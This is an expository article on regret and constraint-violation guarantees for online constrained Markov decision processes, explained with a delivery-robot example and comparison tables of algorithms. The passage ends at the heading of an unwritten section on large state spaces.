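# Online constrained Markov decision processes with adversarially chosen costs: which regret and violation guarantees are achievable

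## What is the learning problem, and what do regret and violation measure?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a sequence of decisions under a safety or resource limit. An agent moves through a set of states by choosing actions. Each action earns a reward and incurs a cost, and the next state depends partly on chance. The agent's expected total cost must stay below a given limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. Typical applications are vehicles that must not crash, programs that bid for advertising space on a budget, and recommender systems that must not show users offensive material.

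In the online version of the problem, the agent, or learner, does not know the environment at the start and must discover it while acting over K episodes of H steps each (many papers write T and L). The costs may come from a fixed distribution, or an adversary may choose a new cost function for every episode. Allowing an adversary means assuming nothing about how costs change, so a guarantee against it also covers shifting traffic or weather. The adversary can also be a real opponent. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, mention defenders of computer systems who face attackers. Researchers had allowed adversarial rewards for some years before Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, gave the first guarantees for adversarial costs.

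Regret is the total reward the learner loses relative to a good fixed policy, and violation is the total amount by which its costs exceed the limit. How small both can be at once depends heavily on which fixed policy is the benchmark, whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, and how much of the cost function the learner observes.

### A robot with two decisions

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot operates in episodes of H = 2 steps. It starts at a depot and takes either the main hall or a back corridor. The hall leads to a crowded lobby with probability 0.5 and to an empty lobby otherwise. The corridor always leads to the empty lobby. In the lobby, the robot drives either fast or slowly. Saving time earns reward, and driving fast among people incurs a safety cost.

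| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Visit probability, best safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | hall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Depot | corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowded lobby | fast | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Crowded lobby | slow | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Empty lobby | fast | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Empty lobby | slow | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The limit on the expected total cost is 0, and negative costs represent slack. Some papers instead use costs between 0 and 1 and limit the expected total cost to a threshold α. Subtracting α/H from the cost of every step converts that version to this one.

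A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Episode k runs as follows.

1. The environment fixes a reward function rₖ and a cost function dₖ, without showing them to the learner.
2. The learner picks a policy πₖ, using only what it observed in earlier episodes.
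3. From the starting state, the learner draws an action from πₖ at each step, and the environment draws the next state from P, until H steps have passed.
4. The learner receives feedback on the rewards and costs and updates its estimates.

The learner knows the states, the actions and H. It does not know P and can learn about P only from the transitions it observes.

### Expected cost as an inner product

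Let x be the probability that the robot takes the hall and y the probability that it drives fast in the crowd. Its expected cost is then 0.5xy + 0.1x − 0.2. The product xy complicates the problem because it makes the cost nonlinear in the policy. With more steps, the products have more factors.

A change of variables removes the problem. The occupancy measure of a policy is the vector q whose entry q(s, a) is the probability that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. (If a state can occur at several steps, one makes a separate copy of it for each step.) The expected total cost is the sum, over the steps, of the expected cost at that step. The expected cost at a step is the sum, over the state-action pairs, of the pair's cost times the probability of visiting it. Hence

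expected cost of π = Σ d(s, a) · q(s, a) = d·q,

the inner product of the cost vector with the occupancy measure. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, write the argument out in three lines. Expected reward is r·q for the same reason. In the table, the last column gives a cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0 and a reward of 1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6.

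A vector is an occupancy measure if its entries are non-negative, its entries for the first step sum to 1, and the total for each later state equals the probability of moving into that state from the previous step. In the example, the total for the crowded lobby must equal half the entry for the hall, and the total for the empty lobby must equal the other half plus the entry for the corridor. The entries of every step then sum to 1, and the whole vector sums to H, here 2. These conditions are linear, so the valid vectors form a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. Each valid vector yields a policy through π(a | s) = q(s, a) / Σ_b q(s, b). In the crowded lobby, for instance, the robot drives fast with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

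When P is known, choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a point in a polytope, and the best safe policy maximises r·q over the polytope subject to d·q ≤ 0, which is a linear program. A learner that does not know P has to work with an estimate of the polytope.

The robot's best safe policy chooses some actions at random, which is never necessary in a Markov decision process without constraints. The best deterministic safe policy (hall, slow in the crowd, fast in the empty lobby) earns only 1.5. Efroni and colleagues note that the usual method of working backwards from the last step may also fail. In this example, the constraint allows some speed in the crowd only because the empty lobby, which the robot did not reach on that run, contributes 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 to the expectation. A calculation that covers only what happens from the crowded lobby onward omits this contribution.

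### What the adversary controls and what the learner sees

Costs are stochastic if the environment draws each dₖ independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. Only the mean cost function then matters, and it is the same in every episode. Costs are adversarial if dₖ may change arbitrarily from episode to episode. The adversary may even react to the learner's past actions, as in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026). Rewards can also be stochastic or adversarial, whichever the costs are.

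The transition kernel, however, stays the same in all episodes. If an adversary could change it, a fixed policy would no longer have a fixed occupancy measure and the polytope would change between episodes, as Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) explain in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*. Low regret would then require a number of episodes exponential in H in the worst case, even without constraints. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, built an environment in which reward depends on making all H binary choices correctly, but the observed states don't reveal which choices are correct, so the learner has to search 2ᴴ combinations. Regret there is at least of order min{√(2ᴴK), K}. For H = 30, it grows linearly in K for about the first billion episodes.

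In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin and colleagues (2023) say that this kind of result makes no-regret learning impossible, which is slightly too strong. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that when the learner sees only its own trajectories, the optimal regret is of order √(AᴴSK), with S states and A actions, which grows more slowly than K. They also show that the exponential factor disappears if the learner sees the whole kernel after each episode, but even then an older hardness result rules out any polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear regret. Assuming a fixed kernel is therefore still justified for practical purposes.

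The type of feedback determines how much of dₖ the learner sees. Under full feedback, it sees the whole cost function after the episode, which for the robot is all six costs. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the costs of the state-action pairs it visited. Suppose the robot takes the hall, finds the lobby empty and drives fast. With bandit feedback, it learns the costs of those two actions but not what driving fast in a crowd would have cost in that episode. A later visit can supply the missing information if costs are stochastic, because the mean has not changed, but not if they are adversarial.

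Germano and colleagues assume full feedback on rewards and costs. Zhu and colleagues assume full feedback on adversarial costs but bandit feedback on rewards, and Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues assume bandit feedback on both. Even with full feedback, the learner does not know its own expected cost dₖ·qₖ, because qₖ, the occupancy measure of πₖ, depends on the unknown kernel.

### Weak and strong violation

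There are two ways of adding up the learner's costs over the K episodes:

weak violation = Σₖ dₖ·qₖ

strong violation = Σₖ [dₖ·qₖ]⁺, where [z]⁺ = max{z, 0}.

Episodes with negative expected cost offset those with positive expected cost in the weak sum but count as zero in the strong sum. With several constraints, the violation is the largest of the constraints' individual sums. For stochastic costs, the mean cost function replaces dₖ.

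Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learner whose expected cost is −1 in half of the episodes and +1 in the other half, as happens when safe and unsafe policies alternate. The weak violation is 0, but the strong violation is K/2 because half of the episodes are unsafe.

Suppose the robot follows a reckless policy (hall, then always fast) in one episode out of five and the deterministic safe policy in the other four. The reckless policy earns 2 at an expected cost of 0.4, and the safe one earns 1.5 at −0.1. On average the robot earns 1.6 at a cost of 0, the same as the best safe policy, so its regret and weak violation are both zero at the end of each five-episode cycle. But its strong violation is 0.08K, or 800 over 10,000 episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that such swings also occur in practice, because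 a popular family of algorithms oscillates around the optimum instead of settling on it.

Whether the weak or strong measure is appropriate depends on what the cost represents. The weak measure can suit spending, since a bidding program that underspends on Monday may reasonably overspend on Tuesday. The strong measure is better for collisions because, as Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) remark in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. Any upper bound on the strong measure is also an upper bound on the weak one, but not vice versa. If the strong violation is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can have an expected cost above ε. With V = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 episodes.

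Both measures use the policy's expected cost, so they give little information about any single run, even when the policy is called "safe". The robot's best safe policy has expected cost 0 in every episode, and therefore zero strong violation, but one run in ten ends with the robot driving fast through a crowd at a cost of 1. Keeping every run safe requires a different kind of constraint. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) mentions one such line of work, on "instantaneous" constraints, which must hold at each step, not just in expectation over the whole trajectory.

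### Regret, and the policy that sets the standard

Regret compares the learner with one fixed policy, chosen with full knowledge of all K episodes. If q* is the occupancy measure of that benchmark policy, then

regret = Σₖ rₖ·q* − Σₖ rₖ·qₖ.

Regret can be negative, since a learner that ignores the limit can outperform a benchmark that respects it. With the costs in the table, the reckless robot has a regret of −0.4 and a violation of 0.4 per episode. A robot that always takes the corridor and then drives fast has no violation and a regret of 0.6 per episode. Either quantity is easy to control alone, so a useful guarantee must bound both.

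For stochastic costs the benchmark is the best policy whose mean cost is at most 0. Adversarial costs leave a choice, because "safe" can now mean two things:

- The every-episode benchmark maximises Σₖ rₖ·q subject to dₖ·q ≤ 0 for every single k.
- The average benchmark maximises the same sum subject to (1/K) Σₖ dₖ·q ≤ 0.

The average benchmark's reward is always at least as high as the every-episode benchmark's. If dₖ·q ≤ 0 in every episode, then the average of dₖ·q over episodes is also at most 0, so the average benchmark is a maximum over a set that includes every policy eligible for the every-episode benchmark. Regret against the average benchmark is therefore at least as large, and any upper bound on it also bounds regret against the every-episode benchmark.

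To see a gap, suppose that in every second episode the crowded lobby contains only parked luggage, so driving fast there costs 0. A policy that is safe in every episode must still meet the limit when the lobby contains people, so it earns 1.6 as before. For the average benchmark, driving fast in the crowded lobby costs 0.5 on average, so the benchmark policy can do so with probability 0.4 and earn 1.7. Its expected cost alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, so it has a strong violation of 0.05K.

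The gap can be much larger than this. Suppose there is a single state with two actions. The first has reward 1 and a cost that alternates between +1 and −1, and the second has reward 0 and cost 0. Over an even number K of episodes, the average benchmark always takes the first action, for a total reward of K. The every-episode benchmark can't take that action with any positive probability, so its total reward is 0. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues describe this gap when they write that a policy safe on average can do arbitrarily better than one safe in every round.

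Researchers use the weaker, every-episode benchmark mainly because of a 2009 theorem by Shie Mannor and colleagues, which shows that no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret against the average benchmark and sublinear violation. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) attributes the shift to the every-episode benchmark to this result. That paper is about online convex optimisation, a simpler problem with one decision per round and no states.

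The terminology is confusing because some authors call the every-episode requirement "stronger" while others call the resulting benchmark "weaker". Both are right, since a stricter requirement on the benchmark produces a competitor that is easier to match. The requirement also fits naturally with strong violation, because a competitor that never exceeds the limit gives the learner something to imitate in each round. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) makes this connection explicitly.

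The every-round benchmark is an easier target, but *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) calls it very restrictive because it excludes strategies that balance their costs over a longer window. The paper notes a compromise in which the benchmark must be safe over every window of a given length. The every-episode benchmark may also fail to exist, because a single episode in which all actions cost slightly too much leaves no eligible policy.

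### Room to spare

Many guarantees assume Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies the constraints strictly. The margin ρ is the largest slack a policy can achieve. For stochastic costs with mean d̄, ρ is the maximum of −d̄·q over all occupancy measures q. For adversarial costs, a single policy must have this slack in every episode, so ρ is the maximum over q of the smallest value of −dₖ·q across episodes k. In the robot example, the corridor has an expected cost of −0.2 both on days with people and on days with luggage, and no policy has a lower cost on both kinds of day, so ρ = 0.2.

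The margin ρ matters because it determines how often the learner must play the safest policy to correct a violation. Suppose the learner's preferred policy exceeds the limit by ε. The learner can meet the limit by playing the safest policy with probability λ and the preferred one otherwise, where (1 − λ)ε = λρ, so λ = ε/(ε + ρ). With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, it must play the safest policy in a third of its episodes. With ρ = 0.01, that rises to about nine tenths. This is one reason 1/ρ appears in so many regret bounds.

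A policy with margin ρ may exist without the learner knowing it. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) therefore distinguishes ρ from the margin of a safe policy given to the learner at the start, which may be much smaller. For their results on adversarial costs, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues define ρ more strictly, requiring a margin at every state-action pair the policy visits. Under that definition, the robot's margin is 0 because both actions at the depot cost exactly 0.

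### Reading a rate

Results in this field take the form "regret and violation of order √K". A quantity that grows more slowly than K is sublinear, and its average per episode tends to zero. For K = 10,000 episodes, √K is 100, or 0.01 per episode; for a million episodes, it is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode. A rate of K^(3/4) gives 1,000 for 10,000 episodes, or 0.1 per episode. With linear growth, such as the 0.05K above, the average never improves. The guarantees typically hold with high probability rather than with certainty, because the learner's observations are random.

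The notation Õ(√K) hides constants and logarithms, and in statements about K alone it usually also hides factors that depend on the size of the problem. These hidden factors can be large. For stochastic costs, Efroni and colleagues prove a bound whose leading term is H²√(SNK), where N is the largest number of states that can follow a given state and action. With H = S = N = 10 and K = 10,000, this term is 100,000, which is the most reward a learner could lose in 10,000 episodes of ten steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a million episodes, the term is 1 per episode out of a possible 10.

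A small margin ρ can also make a bound uninformative. A bound of √K/ρ is sublinear in K for any fixed ρ, but with K = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01 it equals K. Germano and colleagues criticize earlier work for treating ρ as a constant and hiding it in the notation.

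## What can be guaranteed when costs come from a fixed distribution?

When costs are stochastic, a learner that knows no safe policy can keep both its regret and its strong violation to Õ(√K). A learner that knows one strictly safe policy from the start can stay within the cost limit in every episode and still have regret of order √K. Both results hold even if an adversary chooses the rewards, so they are a natural standard for guarantees under adversarial costs.

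### Optimistic cost estimates

Stochastic costs are learnable because their mean does not change. After n visits to a state-action pair, the average of the observed costs is within roughly 1/√n of the true mean. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use a confidence width of

ξ = √(4 ln(KSAm/δ) / n)

for costs in an interval of length 1, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of constraints and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With six state-action pairs, as in the robot example, K = 10,000, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the width is about 7.5/√n. That is 0.75 after 100 visits and 0.075 after 10,000. Adversarial costs allow no such estimate, and if costs merely drift, the error also depends on the corruption C.

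The learner uses the widths optimistically, subtracting ξ from every estimated cost and allowing any policy whose expected cost is at most 0 under these reduced estimates. As long as each true mean is within ξ of its estimate, the reduced estimates never exceed the true means, so the allowed set contains every safe policy, including the best one. It also contains some unsafe policies, but it shrinks towards the true safe set as the widths shrink.

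Suppose the robot knows everything except the mean cost of driving fast in the crowd, which is 1. Its current estimate is 0.95 with a width of 0.3, so it plans with a cost of 0.65. If it takes the hall and drives fast in the crowd with probability y, the planned cost is 0.5 × 0.65y − 0.1, which allows y = 0.31 instead of the correct 0.2. The robot then earns about 1.65, more than the 1.6 of the best safe policy, but at a true expected cost of 0.05. Driving fast in the crowd more often corrects this mistake, because it gives the robot more observations of the cost it underestimated.

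To bound the total violation, let d̄ be the mean cost function, d̂ₖ its estimate before episode k and ξₖ the vector of widths. The learner plans with an occupancy measure q̂ₖ, but its policy really produces qₖ, because the estimated transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Then

d̄·qₖ ≤ (d̂ₖ + ξₖ)·qₖ = (d̂ₖ − ξₖ)·qₖ + 2ξₖ·qₖ ≤ 2ξₖ·qₖ + ‖qₖ − q̂ₖ‖₁.

The last step uses the planning rule (d̂ₖ − ξₖ)·q̂ₖ ≤ 0. Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the bound also covers the positive part of the cost. Summing over episodes then bounds the strong violation, in which safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones.

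The last step is to add up the widths. For a single pair visited n times, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. The total over all pairs is largest when the HK visits are spread evenly over the SA pairs, which gives 2√(SAHK). The inner product ξₖ·qₖ uses expected rather than actual visits, but the difference averages out at the same rate. The transition estimates also improve at a rate of 1/√n, and their errors add up to at most order HS√(AK). (S here counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur.) The transition errors are the larger contribution, so in these bounds most of the violation comes from not knowing the transitions rather than the costs.

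The same calculation bounds regret. The best safe policy is always in the allowed set, so the plan's estimated reward, with the widths added, is at least as high as that policy's. The learner can earn less reward than the best safe policy only through estimation errors, which again add up to order √K.

### What Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta proved

Efroni and colleagues turned this argument into algorithms in 2020. They also considered a strong version of regret, which adds up the learner's shortfalls in reward only over episodes where it earns less than the benchmark, so an unsafe episode that beats the benchmark cannot offset a poor one.

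Efroni's paper has strong guarantees for two of its four algorithms and weak ones for the other two. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists the same √K bound on violation for all four, without separating weak from strong. The 2025 paper by Stradi and colleagues leaves Efroni's work out of its list of earlier research on hard constraints.

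| Algorithm | Computation before each episode | Regret and violation, both Õ(√K) |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear program with about S²AH variables | Strong |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program with about SAH variables | Strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | Best policy for reward minus priced cost | Weak |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | One small policy update | Weak |

OptCMDP searches for the best combination of a policy and a transition kernel within the confidence intervals. Its variables are the probabilities of being in state s, taking action a and moving to s′, which keeps the problem linear. OptCMDP-bonus treats the estimated kernel as correct and lowers the costs further to allow for the error. Its linear program is smaller, but its guarantee is worse. With H = 10, A = 5, ten states and up to ten possible successors for each action, the part of the bound that doesn't grow with K is about 66,000 for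 OptCMDP and 550 million for OptCMDP-bonus, ignoring constants and logarithms. Any learner can lose at most 10 per episode, so the second bound guarantees nothing for the first 55 million episodes.

The two linear-programming algorithms don't need Slater's condition, but the other two do. The bounds for those other two contain a quantity ρ, which is the reward that a strictly safe policy gives up divided by its slack, not the Slater margin. Efroni and colleagues thought that these two algorithms had weak guarantees because of how they behave, not because of a gap in the proof, and left open whether such methods could achieve strong guarantees.

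### Prices, oscillation and the return to √K

Solving a linear program with a variable for every state, action and step takes a lot of computation in large environments, so most practical methods are primal-dual. They improve the policy for a combined objective, reward minus λ times cost. For a fixed λ this objective has no separate constraint, so the usual methods for unconstrained problems apply. They raise λ after an episode in which the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it after one in which the estimated cost is below.

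The robot example shows why λ can keep oscillating. Driving fast in the crowd has reward 1 and cost 1, so its reward minus λ times its cost is 1 − λ. If λ is slightly below 1, the best policy always drives fast and has an expected cost of 0.4. If λ is slightly above 1, the best policy never drives fast in the crowd and has an expected cost of −0.1. The best safe policy, which drives fast there with probability 0.2, is never the unique best response to any λ. Suppose the robot always plays a best response and changes λ in proportion to the cost. One episode of always driving fast then raises λ by as much as four episodes of driving slowly in the crowd lower it. The robot therefore repeats the five-episode cycle from the earlier example, and its strong violation grows linearly. Making smaller changes to λ doesn't help, because the increases and decreases shrink by the same factor.

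Müller and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps. The learning rate affected how fast the standard primal-dual method oscillated, but not how large the oscillations were. They stopped the oscillations by adding two terms to the objective. The first rewards randomness in the policy, so the robot's probability of driving fast in the crowd falls smoothly as the Lagrange multiplier rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The second keeps the multiplier from growing too large. With both terms, the problem has a single equilibrium, and the method converges to it.

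However, the added terms make the equilibrium slightly wrong. If their weight is τ, the expected cost at the equilibrium exceeds the limit by τλ. A smaller τ reduces this error but slows convergence. Müller and colleagues choose τ = K^(−1/7) and let the highest permitted price grow as K^(1/14). The error per episode can then be as large as K^(−1/14), which adds up to K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, over K episodes. This was the first sublinear bound on strong regret and strong violation for an efficient primal-dual method. In the simulations, they set the parameters by trial because the benefit would have taken many episodes to appear with the theoretical values. The modified method's oscillations died down, but the standard method still had lower weak regret.

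Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, improved the rate to K^(6/7). They shrink the weight and the learning rate over time, so the algorithm does not need K in advance. Their guarantee, called uniform PAC (probably approximately correct), is that with high probability, simultaneously for every ε > 0, at most about ε⁻⁷ episodes have a reward shortfall or a violation above ε, even if learning never stops. The policies therefore converge to an optimal safe policy. A √K regret bound alone doesn't imply convergence, because it allows large errors to keep occurring at ever longer intervals. For simplicity, they assume that the learner knows the reward and cost functions and must learn only the transitions, but they say that the extension to unknown stochastic rewards and costs is not difficult.

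*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves √K strong regret and violation by changing how the Lagrange multiplier is set. Its algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the multiplier to (H + 1)/ρ if the current policy's optimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit, and to 0 otherwise. Switching between these values can change the objective abruptly from one episode to the next, so CPD-PO updates the policy with an existing algorithm for unconstrained problems with adversarial rewards, which can handle such changes.

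The penalty of (H + 1)/ρ per unit of violation is large enough to outweigh any reward gained by exceeding the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit by ε, mixing it with the policy that has margin ρ, chosen with probability ε/(ε + ρ), makes it safe, as before, and the mixture cannot earn more than the best safe policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, mixing lowers the reward by at most Hε/ρ. The unsafe policy can therefore beat the benchmark by at most Hε/ρ, while its penalty is (H + 1)ε/ρ. Apart from estimation errors, no episode can exceed the benchmark in reward minus penalty, so no unusually good episode can offset a bad one in the regret sum. The penalty also exceeds the gain by at least ε/ρ. Summed over episodes, this excess is at most of order √K/ρ, so the strong violation is at most of order √K, without the factor 1/ρ that remains in the strong regret.

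Ignoring constants, the bound on the average violation per episode falls to 0.01 after 10²⁸ episodes at the rate of Müller and colleagues, 10¹⁴ at that of Kitamura and colleagues, and 10,000 at √K. However, CPD-PO needs ρ as an input, which a learner in an unknown environment may not have. OptCMDP achieves strong √K bounds without ρ, but has to solve its large linear program before every episode.

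A strong bound can also make most episodes strictly safe. Müller and colleagues point out that the learner can aim for a slightly tighter limit than the real one. With a √K bound and a limit tightened by K^(−1/4), at most about K^(3/4) episodes exceed the real limit. For a million episodes, again ignoring constants, that means tightening the limit by about 0.03 and accepting up to about 32,000 unsafe episodes, or 3%.

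### Adversarial rewards

The optimistic set depends only on costs and transitions, so adversarial rewards don't affect it. The learner needs a method that handles changing rewards and always chooses a policy from the current set. The best safe policy in hindsight is in every such set, so it remains a valid competitor throughout.

*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees of this kind for unknown transitions. Its primal-dual algorithm has regret and weak violation of order HS√(AK), and the regret is within a factor of about √(HS) of the lower bound. The algorithm doesn't need the usual form of Slater's condition, but it does need full feedback on rewards and costs.

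Stradi and colleagues extended this to bandit feedback and strong violation in their 2025 paper. They distinguish three cases by what the learner knows about safe policies.

In the first case, a safe policy exists, possibly with no margin, but the learner does not know which policy is safe. The algorithm SV-OPS has regret and strong violation of order HS√(AK). After each episode, it raises the planned probabilities of state-action pairs that did well and lowers those of pairs that did badly, then moves to the closest occupancy measure in the optimistic set. Since the learner sees only the rewards along its own path, SV-OPS divides each observed loss (the reward it missed) by an upper bound on the probability of visiting the state-action pair where the loss occurred, so losses the learner rarely sees count for more when it does see them.

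In the second case, the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its expected cost. The algorithm S-OPS then meets the limit in every episode with high probability and still has regret of order √K. Some such knowledge is necessary because the learner cannot tell at the start which actions are unsafe without trying them. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every round, even in problems with a single state.

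In the third case, a strictly safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know one. The algorithm CV-OPS first searches for such a policy and then runs S-OPS with it. During the search, one learning method picks policies with low cost while a second picks the constraint that they violate most. The search stops when the observed slack clearly exceeds what chance and learning errors could explain. The safe policy is then a random choice among the policies played so far, and it has a margin of at least ρ/2.

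CV-OPS violates the constraints only during its search, whose length does not depend on K, so its strong violation is constant in K. However, the bound on this violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, which is 16 for ρ = 0.5 and 160,000 for ρ = 0.05. The bound for SV-OPS grows as √K, which is 1,000 for a million episodes. Ignoring other factors, SV-OPS then has the better violation bound whenever ρ is below 0.18. Liu and colleagues had earlier obtained a constant violation for stochastic rewards without a known safe policy, but they used the weak measure of violation. Their algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, also requires the learner to know the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, though not the policy itself.

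### Staying safe from the first episode

Let d be the margin of the safe policy that the learner knows at the start. (It is a single number, unlike the cost functions dₖ and d̄.) For the robot, the known policy might be to take the corridor and then drive fast, with d = 0.2. S-OPS runs each episode as follows.

1. It chooses a candidate policy from the optimistic set, as SV-OPS would. The candidate promises high reward but may be unsafe.
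2. It computes a pessimistic bound on the candidate's expected cost. For this it adds the confidence widths to the estimated costs and uses the highest visit probabilities that the transition data allow.
3. If the pessimistic bound exceeds the limit by ε, it plays the known safe policy with probability λ = ε/(ε + d) and the candidate otherwise. If the bound is within the limit, it always plays the candidate.
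4. It follows the selected policy for the whole episode, observes the costs and rewards on its path and updates its estimates.

The third step applies the earlier mixing rule with d in place of ρ, which keeps the combined expected cost within the limit. In the first episode, the robot may know only that no step costs more than 1, so the pessimistic bound is 2 and λ = 2/2.2, or about 0.91. Even then, it plays the candidate with probability 1/11 and can learn from doing so, and it plays the candidate more often as the bound falls. "Safe in every episode" refers to the expected cost before the random choice between the two policies. If the robot draws the candidate, that policy's own expected cost may exceed the limit.

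Optimism and pessimism thus have separate tasks. If the learner also chose its candidates pessimistically, it might never try a good policy whose cost is still uncertain. OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm by Liu and colleagues for stochastic rewards, does choose its candidates pessimistically. It plays only the known policy until its pessimistic cost estimate shows enough slack, then chooses only among policies that pass the pessimistic test. To compensate for the good policies this excludes, it adds a large bonus to the estimated rewards of rarely visited pairs. Its violation is zero and its regret is of order √K/d, plus a term of order 1/d² for margins below 1. According to Zuo and Stradi, DOPE+, a later algorithm for stochastic rewards, has the same dependence on K and d but a better dependence on episode length.

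The original regret bound for S-OPS was of order √K/d² when d is below 1. Zuo and Stradi showed that the same algorithm has regret of order √K/d. The rule in step 3 implies λd = (1 − λ)ε, so the reward lost by playing the safe policy is at most Hλ = (H/d)(1 − λ)ε per episode. The learner plays the candidate with probability 1 − λ, and each time it does, the uncertainty behind ε shrinks. The sum of (1 − λ)ε over episodes is therefore only of order √K. The earlier proof summed the ε's without the weights 1 − λ and then allowed for the smallest possible value of 1 − λ, which introduced a second factor of 1/d.

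### Finding a larger margin safely

If d is much smaller than ρ, S-OPS must play its known policy more often than it would with the safest policy available. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS first searches for a policy with a larger margin, without exceeding the limit, and then runs S-OPS with that policy.

During the search, MA-OPS keeps two estimates. The optimistic estimate is the largest margin that any policy could have given the data so far, and MA-OPS takes a policy that would achieve it as the new policy. The pessimistic estimate is the margin that the new policy is certain to have. Until the search ends, MA-OPS plays the new policy only as often as the mixing rule of S-OPS permits. The search ends when either the original policy or the new one is certain to have a margin of at least half the optimistic estimate. The optimistic estimate is never below ρ, so the selected policy has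 a margin of at least ρ/2.

The search takes of order 1/(dρ) episodes, and the total regret is of order

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The small margin d now affects only the fixed regret term from the search. For margins of at most 1/8 and runs of at least 1/(dρ) episodes, Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve either term by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

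The first term can be explained with two environments that differ only in the mean cost of the most rewarding action, which is exactly at the limit in one and about 1/√K above it in the other. The learner cannot reliably tell them apart even after K observations. To be safe in the second environment, it must choose something else with probability about 1/(ρ√K) in every episode, which reduces its reward by √K/ρ over K episodes. Stradi and colleagues had already shown that this loss is unavoidable for any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K. SV-OPS avoids the factor 1/ρ because it allows violation of order √K.

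The second term comes from the search. Suppose there are two rewarding actions, one of which has margin ρ, and the learner doesn't know which. It starts with a known but poor policy of margin d, which lets it safely try the two actions with probability only about d/ρ per episode. Telling them apart takes about 1/ρ² trials, which requires about 1/(dρ) episodes, and the learner has to play the starting policy in most of them.

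Suppose K = 1,000,000, d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5. The table ignores all constants and all factors that depend on the size of the problem. The formulas hold for margins below 1.

| Algorithm | Safe policy known? | Rewards | Regret bound | In numbers | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS | No | Adversarial | √K | 1,000 | √K = 1,000 |
| CV-OPS | No | Adversarial | √K/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 4,016 | 1/ρ⁴ = 16 |
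| OptPess-LP, DOPE+ | Yes | Stochastic | √K/d + 1/d² | 20,400 | 0 |
| S-OPS, original proof | Yes | Adversarial | √K/d² | 400,000 | 0 |
| S-OPS, new proof | Yes | Adversarial | √K/d | 20,000 | 0 |
| MA-OPS | Yes | Adversarial | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 2,040 | 0 |

The search in MA-OPS adds 40 to the regret bound but lowers the main term from 20,000 to 2,000. The resulting bound is only about twice that of SV-OPS, although MA-OPS never exceeds the limit. On these figures, a learner that has any strictly safe policy can avoid all violations with a surprisingly small increase in its regret bound.

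The table ignores factors that raise the bound on the length of the search. The full bound is H²S²A/(dρ) episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With ten steps, 100 states and five actions, it rises from 40 episodes to 200 million. This is a worst-case bound, and actual searches may be far shorter, but for a problem of that size the theory does not guarantee that MA-OPS will finish its search within a million episodes.

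### Large state spaces

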